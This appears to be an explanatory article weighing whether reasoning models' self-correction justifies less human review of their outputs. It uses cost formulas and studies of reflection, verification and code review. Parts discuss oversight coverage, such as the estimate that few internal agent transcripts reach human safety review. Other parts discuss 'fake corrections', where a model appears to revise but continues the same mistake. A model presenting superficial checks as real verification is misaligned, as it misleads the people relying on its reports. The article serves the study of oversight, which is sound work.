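# Does self-correction in reasoning models justify reducing human review?

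## What is self-correction, and why might it reduce the need for human review?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it gives its answer. As it works, it often returns to an earlier step, finds a mistake and changes the result. This is self-correction if the change turns a wrong intermediate result or answer into a right one without human intervention. Some developers and users, chiefly people who use these models to write software, conclude that if a model corrects its own mistakes, people can check less of its output. That conclusion rests on several separate claims about the errors that remain, and an organisation could accept some of them without accepting the others.

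### How reasoning models learn to check their work

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. To turn it into a reasoning model, they then use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known numerical results or programming tasks with tests.

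The model writes several attempts at each problem. The checking program rewards each attempt based on its final answer, for instance with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the text of successful attempts more probable and the text of failed attempts less probable. One common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. These differences set the direction and size of the adjustment. The process repeats over many problems.

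Reasoning models can learn to check their work without being instructed to. Training that rewards the final answer gives an attempt with a corrected mistake the same reward as an attempt with no mistake, so checking becomes more common wherever it raises the chance of a right answer. But this reward does not distinguish a real check from a sentence that only looks like one. It also requires a program that can grade the answer, and such a program is far easier to write for a sum than for a legal memorandum or a database design.

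Take an invented example. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5, and the model's working runs:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the answer is 53. Wait, 15 is a multiple of both, and I have counted it twice. The numbers I counted twice are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. That makes 6, and 53 − 6 = 47. The answer is 47.

Reflection is the part of the working that follows the first candidate answer, which here is 53. Judging that 53 is wrong is self-verification. Replacing it with 47 is self-correction, which depends on self-verification. Reflection can also lead the model to confirm a right answer, confirm a wrong one, or abandon a right one. If the person asking had wanted multiples of 3 or 5 but not of both, the right answer would be 41. Recounting would never lead the model to it, because the mistake would be in how the model read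 the question.

Self-verification may also produce a confidence score, such as "90% confident", which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that gives 80% confidence to every answer, and is right on 80% of them, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its score can't help a reviewer decide which answers to check.

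People use the word "self-correction" for three processes that differ in how the model learns of a mistake. In the example above, the model revises within one chain of working, using only what it has already written. In a prompted second pass, a user or a program hands back the finished answer and asks the model to look for mistakes, which gives it a fresh start but no new facts. In the third process, the model gets new facts from an external check and then revises. An external check is a test whose result does not depend on the model's own judgement, such as running the code or passing a proof to a proof checker. The boundary blurs when a model writes its own tests. Running them gives an external result, but the model chose what to test, and if it has misread the task, it may well write tests that fit the misreading. Because the three processes detect mistakes differently, evidence that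 one works is weak evidence that the other two do.

### What human review is for

In human review, a person examines an output before anyone uses it and can correct or reject it. In software, people usually review pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a shared body of code. The obvious purpose of review is to catch errors. How well it does so depends on the review rate (r), the share of outputs that a person reviews, and the catch rate (d), the share of reviewed wrong outputs that the reviewer finds and corrects. An escaped error is one that is still in the output when someone uses it.

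Organisations can also use review to estimate how often their model is wrong. If reviewers find faults in 6 of 200 outputs, and past tests suggest they catch about half of all faults, then about 12 outputs, or 6%, were probably faulty. An organisation that stops reviewing loses this estimate and has to wait for complaints. It can get the estimate more cheaply by auditing, which means carefully checking a random sample of outputs. The sample has to be drawn from all outputs, because checking only the doubtful ones would miss errors among the confident ones.

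Human review also makes someone responsible for each change. Employers and courts can hold the person who approved it to account, but they cannot hold a model to account in the same way, however well it corrects itself. According to Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, reading each other's changes also taught teams how their system fitted together, although nobody had designed code review for that purpose.

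The balance between these purposes is already shifting. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company and found that AI pushes reviewers towards high-level concerns such as design and intent. A model checking its own code has the least information about these concerns, because someone else decided what the code should do.

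### Who argues for less review

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.7 model "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back". It also said users reported that they could hand over their hardest coding work, of a kind that had previously needed close supervision. Anthropic now has newer models, including those in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the Opus 4.7 announcement remains a clear statement of the idea that self-checking might reduce the need for supervision. The announcement is weak evidence for that idea because it is a seller's account of what satisfied users reported, and users who supervise less closely also see fewer of the mistakes. It is also unclear from the wording whether the model verifies its outputs by rereading them or by running something.

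Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's staff had corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the previous year. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the coding tasks that were most open-ended, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. A session counted as a success if another Claude model judged that Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The trend is so large that real improvement probably explains most of it, but the measure cannot fully distinguish fewer mistakes from mistakes that neither the user nor the judging model noticed.

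Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company later estimated that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that caused past incidents on its claude.ai service. This is a good argument for adding an automated reviewer but a much weaker one for removing the human reviewer, because about two thirds of those bugs would still have got through.

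Some developers have gone further. "I don't read code anymore," wrote Bronsdon (2026) in *My Robot Army*, a newsletter article that urges other developers to stop too. His procedure adds several checks to self-correction. One agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, writes a change, inspects it and runs automated tests. Models from a different developer's family then review the change, and a lead model verifies their findings and repeats the checks on the final version. Bronsdon himself settles the questions that call for judgement, and he exempts critical code from his advice. He uses a second family to avoid correlated errors, which are errors that two checkers, or a model and its checker, make on the same items more often than they would by chance, but he concedes that different families can still make the same mistake. His article carries a sponsor's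 advertisement, and he discloses that he has consulted for one of the suppliers he names.

It is harder to establish how common such arrangements are. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those same agents had written. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as changes written by people. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

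Much of the pressure to review less comes from the volume of code and has little to do with its reliability. In the same survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta showing that, over a year, significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 106% and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code for review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling. AI review may not relieve the strain by itself, since Murphy-Hill found no correlation between using it and having less difficulty keeping up. The shortage of reviewers matters when deciding how much to review, but it is not evidence that unreviewed code is sound.

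Inside AI companies, people already read very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that under 0.01% of internal agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. From OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, the report infers that between 0.001% and 0.01% of their coding runs went forward for review. Its Anthropic estimate combines that company's August 2026 risk report and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most 0.0001% of the total. The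 Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

These percentages describe a search for harmful or unwanted behaviour by agents. Engineers may separately read the code that the agents produce, so 0.01% is not necessarily the review rate for correctness. Monitors had also already selected the transcripts that people read, so reading them does not audit the rest.

### The argument in four premises

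Murphy-Hill describes a debate between two imagined futures, one in which people stay firmly in the review process and one in which agents merge their changes with no human involvement, and finds that both rest on folk wisdom. To test the case for less review, it helps to write it out as premises:

1. Self-correction lowers the error rate.
2. The errors that remain are no costlier than the earlier ones.
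3. The errors that remain are no harder for a reviewer to catch.
4. The saving from a cut in review exceeds the added loss from escaped errors.

Self-correction removes the errors that a model can recognise, and the remaining errors may differ in how much harm they do and how easy they are to notice. Arguments for less review tend to focus on the lower error rate and overlook this possibility. In the counting example, the model fixed the double count, which a reviewer could also have found by following the arithmetic. If the model had misread the question, that error would have remained, and the arithmetic would have looked correct.

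Since errors differ in this way, a calculation has to treat them by error class, a group of errors of one kind with its own frequency, catch rate and cost. Let pₖ be the frequency of class k, that is, the share of outputs with an error of that class before any review. Let dₖ be its catch rate, Lₖ the loss from one escaped error of that class, and h the cost of one review. At a review rate of r, the expected cost per output is

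**C(r) = Σₖ pₖ(1 − r·dₖ)Lₖ + r·h**

The formula can be derived from a single output, which has an error of class k with probability pₖ. A person reviews the output with probability r and, if they do, catches the error with probability dₖ. The error therefore goes uncaught with probability 1 − r·dₖ, in which case it causes a loss of Lₖ. Summing pₖ(1 − r·dₖ)Lₖ over the classes gives the expected loss, and r·h is the expected spending on review. The formula assumes that outputs are chosen for review independently of whether they contain errors, and that h includes the cost of repairing the errors the reviewer finds.

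One more review therefore costs h and prevents an expected loss of Σₖ pₖdₖLₖ. The fourth premise holds when that loss is smaller than h. The invented figures below use a single error class and a review cost of $8.

| Case | p | d | L | Loss one review prevents | Escaped loss per output, all reviewed | Escaped loss per output, none reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-correction | 0.10 | 0.6 | $200 | $12 | $8 | $20 |
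| Half as many errors | 0.05 | 0.6 | $200 | $6 | $4 | $10 |
| Half as many, twice as costly | 0.05 | 0.6 | $400 | $12 | $8 | $20 |
| Half as many, harder to catch | 0.05 | 0.3 | $200 | $3 | $7 | $10 |

Before self-correction, an $8 review prevents $12 of loss, so it is worth paying for. If self-correction halves the number of errors, the same review prevents only $6 of loss and is no longer worth its cost. But if the remaining errors each cost twice as much, review again prevents $12 of loss and is worth keeping, even though the model makes half as many mistakes.

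When errors are harder to catch, the catch rate falls and each review prevents less loss, so the formula gives an even stronger case for cutting review. But people are also less protected than they believe. Even with every output reviewed, halving the errors reduces the escaped loss only from $8 to $7. A better method of review may then be worth more than either keeping the old one or dropping it.

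Total cost can also fall while harm rises. In the case with half as many errors and nothing else changed, an organisation that drops review altogether lowers its total cost per output from $16 to $10, but the loss from escaped errors rises from $8 to $10. If customers or the public bear that loss and the organisation leaves it out of L, the saving will look larger than it is.

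## How often do reasoning models correct their own mistakes?

Early tests of self-correction prompted models to review their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023), accuracy on reasoning questions tended to fall after this review unless the researchers used the right answers to decide when the model should revise. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024), a survey of the field, also found that prompted models rarely corrected their reasoning without reliable outside feedback. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning check their work without a prompt and are more accurate than earlier models. The main questions now are how much of that accuracy comes from the checking and how many errors it misses.

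### Gains and losses from revision

A model that revises its answers can spoil right ones as well as fix wrong ones. Let a be the accuracy of its first answers, g the share of wrong first answers that it puts right, and b the share of right first answers that it spoils. Right final answers come either from right first answers that the model left alone, a(1 − b), or from wrong ones that it corrected, (1 − a)g. Final accuracy is therefore

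**a(1 − b) + (1 − a)g**

Suppose that, when checking its work, a model corrects 10% of its wrong answers and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. If 80% of its first answers are right, it gains 2 percentage points and loses 1.6, finishing at 80.4%. A model with the same rates that starts at 95% gains only 0.5 points and loses 1.9, finishing at 93.6%, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that it could change.

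Revision raises accuracy only if g/b exceeds a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of the model's first answers, g is the chance that it fixes a wrong answer, and b is the chance that it spoils a right one. The required ratio rises as first answers improve. At 80% accuracy, a model has to be more than 4 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The threshold is 19 times at 95% accuracy and 99 times at 99%.

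Many studies report only the accuracy before and after revision. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong gives the net share of errors removed. This equals g − b·a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of the first answers, g is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and b is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. The net share is lower than g whenever the model changes any right answer to a wrong one. It is more useful than g for decisions about review because it measures how much the error rate has fallen.

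### What happens after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured reflection in eight open reasoning models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Each model produced 3,427 traces, or complete written workings, on five sets of mathematics problems: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME (a hard American school competition), AMC, Olympiad Bench and the easier MATH500. Another language model marked every line of a trace that gave a candidate answer, and a program compared each candidate with the right answer. People checked 426 of the marked candidates and accepted about 94%.

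The researchers counted each step from one candidate answer to the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to its accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. For example, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave about seven candidate answers per trace on the easier MATH500 and about four on the harder AIME 2024.

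Training on long, reflective traces makes models more accurate, even though reflection corrects so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took traces that reached the right answer and cut them off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two ordinary language models on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on the six-answer traces raised final accuracy by 4.05 points compared with training on the one-answer traces. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflection for 0.3. When the traces came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and reflection for 1.15.

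Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In two models, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 and 0.3 points. The researchers also varied the proportion of training traces that contained a real correction, from none to all. This made no clear difference to how often the trained models corrected a wrong answer.

These results are good evidence that most of the improvement appears in the first answer, but weaker evidence that self-correction is rare, because the study counts corrections only from the first candidate answer onward. A model may have fixed several intermediate results by then, and any such fix would show up as a better first answer. More than half of all tokens came before that point, so some of the 3.75 points could come from self-correction that the study's method could not detect.

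The 2% figure is also easy to misread, because confirming a right answer is not a failure. For example, a model might get 90 of 100 problems right at the first attempt and state five candidate answers for each problem. Each answer after the first counts as a reflection, which makes 400 reflections. If the model corrects five of its ten wrong answers, it halves its errors, even though only 1.25% of its reflections are corrections.

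The share of wrong first answers that reflection corrected is more informative. The accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for each model and problem set are enough to calculate the net share.

| Problem set | Qwen3-8B: first → final accuracy | Net share of errors removed | DeepSeek-R1-0528: first → final accuracy | Net share of errors removed | Range across all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
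| MATH500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 30% to 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% | 12% to 28% |
| AMC | 91.6% → 92.8% | 14% | 96.4% → 95.8% | −17% | −29% to 18% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% | 2% to 10% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% | −3% to 9% |
| Average accuracy over the five sets | 81.2% → 84.7% | 19% | 89.1% → 90.6% | 14% | 7% to 19% |

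Some of these percentages are based on very few traces. For example, the negative figure for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on AMC comes from a net loss of two right answers out of 332. But for all eight models, reflection removed at least 30% of errors on the easy MATH500 problems and at most 10% on the hardest ones, from AIME.

Part of that difference may come from how it was measured. About 6% of the candidates that people checked were faulty, and only 5% to 16% of first answers on MATH500 counted as wrong. If the marking model misread a right first answer, the next right answer would look like a correction. A second experiment gives a partial check. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B stop at its first detected answer, its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection adds in the table. The loss was smaller than the table's figure on MATH500 (3.0 points compared with 5.2)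 but larger on AIME 2024 (4.2 compared with 0.4). The detector may have stopped some traces before they contained a real answer, so how much reflection helps on hard problems remains uncertain.

The case for less review depends partly on how much self-correction reduces errors. In the earlier cost example, an $8 review prevented $12 of loss before self-correction. If self-correction reduced errors by 7% to 19%, the review would still prevent $9.70 to $11.20 of loss. Errors would have to fall by a third before the review stopped paying for itself. Most of the eight models achieve that reduction on MATH500, but none does on the other four sets.

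### Rechecks and second solutions

Checks made before the first answer are harder to count because the results they test are scattered through the reasoning. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label each step in traces from four open models, again on mathematics. Steps in which the model examined or revised its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. The researchers divided these steps into rechecks, which test a result already derived, and rethinks, which change the approach to the problem. In Qwen3-8B, 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

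The remaining 5% to 15% found a mistake, well above the 2% in *First Try Matters*. At a rate of 10%, a trace with ten rechecks would contain one correction on average. Corrections partway through the reasoning therefore seem fairly common, although GPT-5 determined what counted as a correction.

To measure how much rechecks improved accuracy, Long and colleagues trained a small program to detect the start of each one. They then inserted a sentence to tell the model that the result needed no further checking. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points in Qwen3-8B, 1.7 in QwQ-32B and 2.5 in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. These losses suggest that rechecks prevented 7% to 9% of the errors the models would otherwise have made. Some of the loss may have come from the reassurance itself, because it was sometimes inserted after a wrong result.

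The researchers also tried suppressing only rechecks similar to earlier ones that had rarely found a mistake. Traces became 8% to 9% shorter, and average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. So a minority of rechecks provides most of the benefit, and the models check far more often than necessary.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), arguing that the extra solutions reasoning models often try after finishing a first one are harmful as well as wasteful. The paper compares first and later solutions from five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It reports that later solutions corrected only 5% to 8% of wrong first solutions on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on GPQA Diamond. In every model, a correct solution followed by a wrong one was more common than the reverse.

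The low rate of rescue fits the other studies, but the evidence of harm is weaker. The paper reports a risk of up to 21.2% that later solutions will mislead a model whose first solution was right. That percentage excludes cases where the first and later solutions were both right, so it greatly overstates b. A wrong later solution also need not become the final answer. If it always did, dropping later solutions would, by the paper's figures, raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 by about four points. In the paper's test of that change alone, accuracy rose by 0.2 points. It changed by no more than that in any of the seven models tested on five problem sets, so later solutions appear to have been mostly useless.

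Stopping the model's reasoning early did not lower its score in Jiang and colleagues' study, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3.8 points in *First Try Matters*. The stopping method may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues interrupted the model at intervals, asked for its answer in four different ways, and stopped it only when the replies agreed. Kang and colleagues stopped the model as soon as an answer appeared. Reflection may be useful until the answer is stable and add little after that.

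Jiang and colleagues also inserted hints that an earlier step was wrong. While Qwen3-8B was still working on its first solution, 67% of its responses to these hints were real corrections. In later solutions, fewer than 5% were real corrections and 64% were what the researchers call fake corrections, in which the wording changes but the reasoning continues from the same mistake. Someone skimming the working could easily mistake a fake correction for a real one.

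*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that checks after the answer did even worse. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all of which were wrong only in their formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the two models had failed to correct and cut off the working at the first wrong answer. They told the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, and they gave it examples. This fixed 43 of the 62.

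A g of 69% is impressive, but the researchers used these instructions only on answers they already knew to be wrong, so the experiment did not measure b. For a model whose first answers are 90% accurate, the instructions would raise accuracy only if they changed fewer than 7.7% of the right answers to wrong ones. An organisation that doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to measure both rates before adopting such a prompt.

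### Reflection compared with repeated sampling

Models tend to be more accurate when they write more text, whatever the text is for, so a fair test of reflection compares it with another use of the same number of tokens. One alternative is repeated sampling, which means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares repeated sampling with seven prompted methods, using open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The paper counts every token a method generates, including those used for criticism and checking.

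None of the seven methods was reliably better than repeated sampling at equal cost in any of 36 comparisons. In the 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own output, it always scored below repeated sampling, reliably so in ten. The methods included Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer, and Reflexion, in which it reviews a failed attempt before trying again. On the smallest model, the published version of Reflexion never led to a second attempt because the model rated its first answer correct every time.

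The 7-billion-parameter model was better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model at choosing between its own answers, but still poor at rewriting them. When the smaller model picked the best of its eight attempts, it scored 8.0 and 11.3 points lower on the two benchmarks than when the most common answer was used. For the larger model, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. With the larger model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that forced a retry still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than repeated sampling.

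Self-correction can look more effective in studies that do not hold the number of tokens equal. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which tests self-correction methods on commonsense questions, mathematics and code. Self-Refine raised accuracy, averaged over several models, from 75.1% to 81.8% on a set of mathematics problems. Reflexion without external tools lowered it from 86.5% to 67.6% on an easier set. On a set of programming tasks, one method that relied only on the model's own judgement raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and another lowered it by 5.3.

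The largest gain in CorrectBench was on GPQA, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A baseline below chance suggests the models were failing to give answers in a usable format, and the second pass may have fixed the format as well as the reasoning. Among the models Tie and colleagues class as reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 gained little from additional correction, while QwQ improved on most sets. With only about 100 questions per set, differences of a few points are unreliable.

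These comparisons are most relevant to adding a step that asks the model to check its answer, and less relevant to the reflection that reasoning models learn in training. Repeated sampling also requires answers that a program can match and count. Two sound pull requests may share almost no lines, so there is no simple way to pick the most common one.

### Evidence that training produces real self-correction

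The best evidence against reliable self-correction comes from tests with planted errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in the success rate when the mistake is in the model's own response. If a model recovers from 80% of mistakes in the user's message but only 20% in its own response, its blind spot is 75%.

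Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%, so these models were often able to correct the mistake but did not start looking for a correction. Reasoning models had small, and sometimes negative, blind spots. One exception was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces instead of through its own reinforcement learning. Its blind spot was 49% on the easiest questions, but only 13% and 0.5% on the two harder sets.

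Qwen3-14B allows a clean comparison because users can turn its reasoning on or off. After a planted mistake, it reached the right answer 12% of the time with reasoning off and 84% with it on. The six reasoning models tested succeeded in 71% to 91% of cases.

Those rates are far above the 7% to 19% net reduction in errors from reflection in *First Try Matters*. The kind of error probably explains most of the gap. Many planted mistakes are ones the model would not have made itself, such as a wrong answer to a trivial sum. The model made the errors in its own first answers despite working through the problem, and it may be unable to recognise them. Tsui cautions that the blind spot measured with planted errors does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models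 caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

Training seems to teach a model to stop and look for mistakes, though teaching it to check well may be much harder. Tsui reduced the blind spot of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model by 76% by training it on just 5,306 traces that included corrections. Kang and colleagues saw no benefit from adding corrective traces, but every version of their training data already contained plenty of checking.

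In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the quality of models' checks on their own work. They had models criticise their own solutions, then trained them on the critiques that reached the right verdict. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this raised average accuracy on three mathematics sets and one science set from 58.5% to 61.7%. Training instead on the same number of the model's own correct solutions raised it to only 59.1%. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded truthful and specific reflections after the critique training raised accuracy to 65.1%.

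Accuracy did improve, but it is unclear whether the models corrected more mistakes. The researchers measured effective reflection as the share of reflective phrases that appeared in correct responses. That share rises whenever accuracy does, even if the additional correct answers were right from the start.

### Other tasks and stronger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems with a single right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested eight leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a more open task. The models had to supply questions for a psychological test in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer and a right answer that takes a little thought to find. They could not copy published items from the test. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of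 them objected.

Only 23% of the questions the models first wrote were valid. The researchers told each model which of its questions had failed, had it explain the failures and write advice for itself, and then let it try again. The share of valid questions rose to 44%, which means the models replaced about 27% of the failed questions with valid ones. That is little better than their 23% success rate on the first attempt, so much of the gain could have come from having another try. When a second attempt failed, it had the same type of fault as the first about 85% of the time. Models marketed for their reasoning ability did no better than the others.

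Even this result overstates how well models correct themselves, because the judges had already identified the failures and there was no risk of spoiling valid questions. However, the judges agreed only moderately well with human graders, and since any one judge could fail a question, they may have rejected some good ones.

There is even less evidence for code. Chen and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis on solutions to competitive programming problems. As in mathematics, unsupported guesses tended to come later in failed attempts than in successful ones, but this does not measure how often models correct their mistakes. Code written for an existing product also has to meet requirements that, unlike those of a competition problem, may not be fully stated.

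The reasoning models in these studies date from 2025, and many are small. Researchers favour open models partly because they can read the complete working, which they need to find the first answer. Given the models' age and size, it would be unwise to apply the measured values of g and b to the strongest models of 2026. Chen and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2, which was newer than their main models, monitored itself more effectively, and *Sample More, Reflect Less* found that larger models were better at choosing between answers. But in *First Try Matters*, larger models did not reliably benefit more from reflection. DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 685 billion parameters, removed a smaller net share of its errors than Qwen3-8B did.

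The arithmetic applies to a model of any size. A stronger model starts with more right answers, so it needs a higher ratio of g to b before revision helps, and a user can't infer its actual ratio from how often "wait" appears in its output. The studies of reflection also leave out the external checks, such as tests, that coding agents now run. Those checks could raise the rate of correction well above any measured here, but the rate would depend heavily on what the tests cover.

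## When can a model tell that an answer is wrong?

A model has to recognise a mistake before it can reliably correct it, so its self-correction can be no better than its self-verification. Recognising a mistake can be far easier than finding the right answer or just as hard, depending on the task, the kind of mistake, and who or what does the checking.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

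Some answers are easier to check than to find. Most people would have to try one divisor after another to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can confirm the answer 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but a finished grid is right if it keeps the printed clues and every row, column and box contains each digit once. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer.

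Checking an answer is easier than finding one only for some kinds of claim. The number 8,053 is prime, meaning that no two smaller whole numbers multiply to it, and no single multiplication can confirm that. The obvious check is to divide it by each of the 24 primes up to 89. One example is enough to show that something exists, but to show that nothing is wrong, a checker has to rule out every possible error. The claims "this change introduces no bugs" and "this summary leaves out nothing important" both require this kind of check.

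For some mistakes, checking an answer is as hard as producing it. As in the earlier counting example, a model that misreads a question will usually check its answer against the same misreading. Similarly, a model that has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe in pregnancy will probably miss the error when it rereads its advice. Rereading can also miss an omission, because the answer has no sentence about the missing point.

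Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found this pattern across nine tasks. Checking by models helped most with Sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle with many conditions to satisfy at once. It helped less with general knowledge, common sense and specialist science, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. It also helped less with matrix multiplication, which a model would typically check by repeating the calculation.

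### Why repeated checks reach a floor

Repeating an unreliable check can catch errors that it missed the first time. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong and that each check misses 20% of the wrong ones. If the checks are independent, an error that one check misses is no more likely than any other to be missed by the next. All three of three checks then miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the wrong answers, so 0.08% of all answers are wrong but pass every check.

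Now suppose that half the wrong answers pass every check, because whatever misled the model while solving misleads it again while checking. Those errors make up 5% of all outputs. Three checks reduce the other wrong answers at the same rate as before, from 5% of outputs to 0.04%, so the total error rate is 5.04%.

| Number of checks | Wrong and passed, independent checks | Wrong and passed, shared blind spot on half the wrong answers |
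|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 5% |

In general, let w be the share of answers that are wrong, s the share of those that fall in the blind spot, and m the chance that one check misses any other wrong answer. After n checks, the share of outputs that are wrong and passed is

**w[s + (1 − s)mⁿ]**

As n grows, mⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches ws. Further checks of the same kind can never push it below that floor.

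Testing a checker once does not show how many errors it would miss every time. A check that misses 20% of errors might miss the same ones on every run, or each run might miss errors independently of the others. If 10% of outputs are wrong to begin with, three checks would leave 2% wrong in the first case and 0.08% in the second. An organisation can find out how many errors persist by running the check several times on answers it knows to be wrong and counting those that every run misses.

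Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI review on psychology papers containing planted errors. Running the same model three times on the same papers found no additional errors, although Litvak did not vary the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

Repeated checks also reject more right answers. If each check rejects 5% of right answers, and one rejection sends an answer back, three independent checks will send back about 14% of the right answers.

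### Checking by the same model or another

If a model misses some of its own errors because it has the same blind spots when checking as when answering, a different model might catch more of them. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each checking model saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and then judged whether the answer was correct. They compared how well models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families.

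They judged each pairing by what they call verifier gain. Imagine that one model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. Let a be the solver's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is

**at / (at + (1 − a)f)**

Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy, a. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 20% of the wrong answers, 97.7% of the accepted answers are right, for a gain of 7.7 points. If the checker can't detect the errors in half of the wrong answers, it accepts all of that half and 20% of the other half, or 60% overall, and the gain falls to 3.4 points. A checker that accepts everything would be right 90% of the time but have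 no gain, so a checker's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness.

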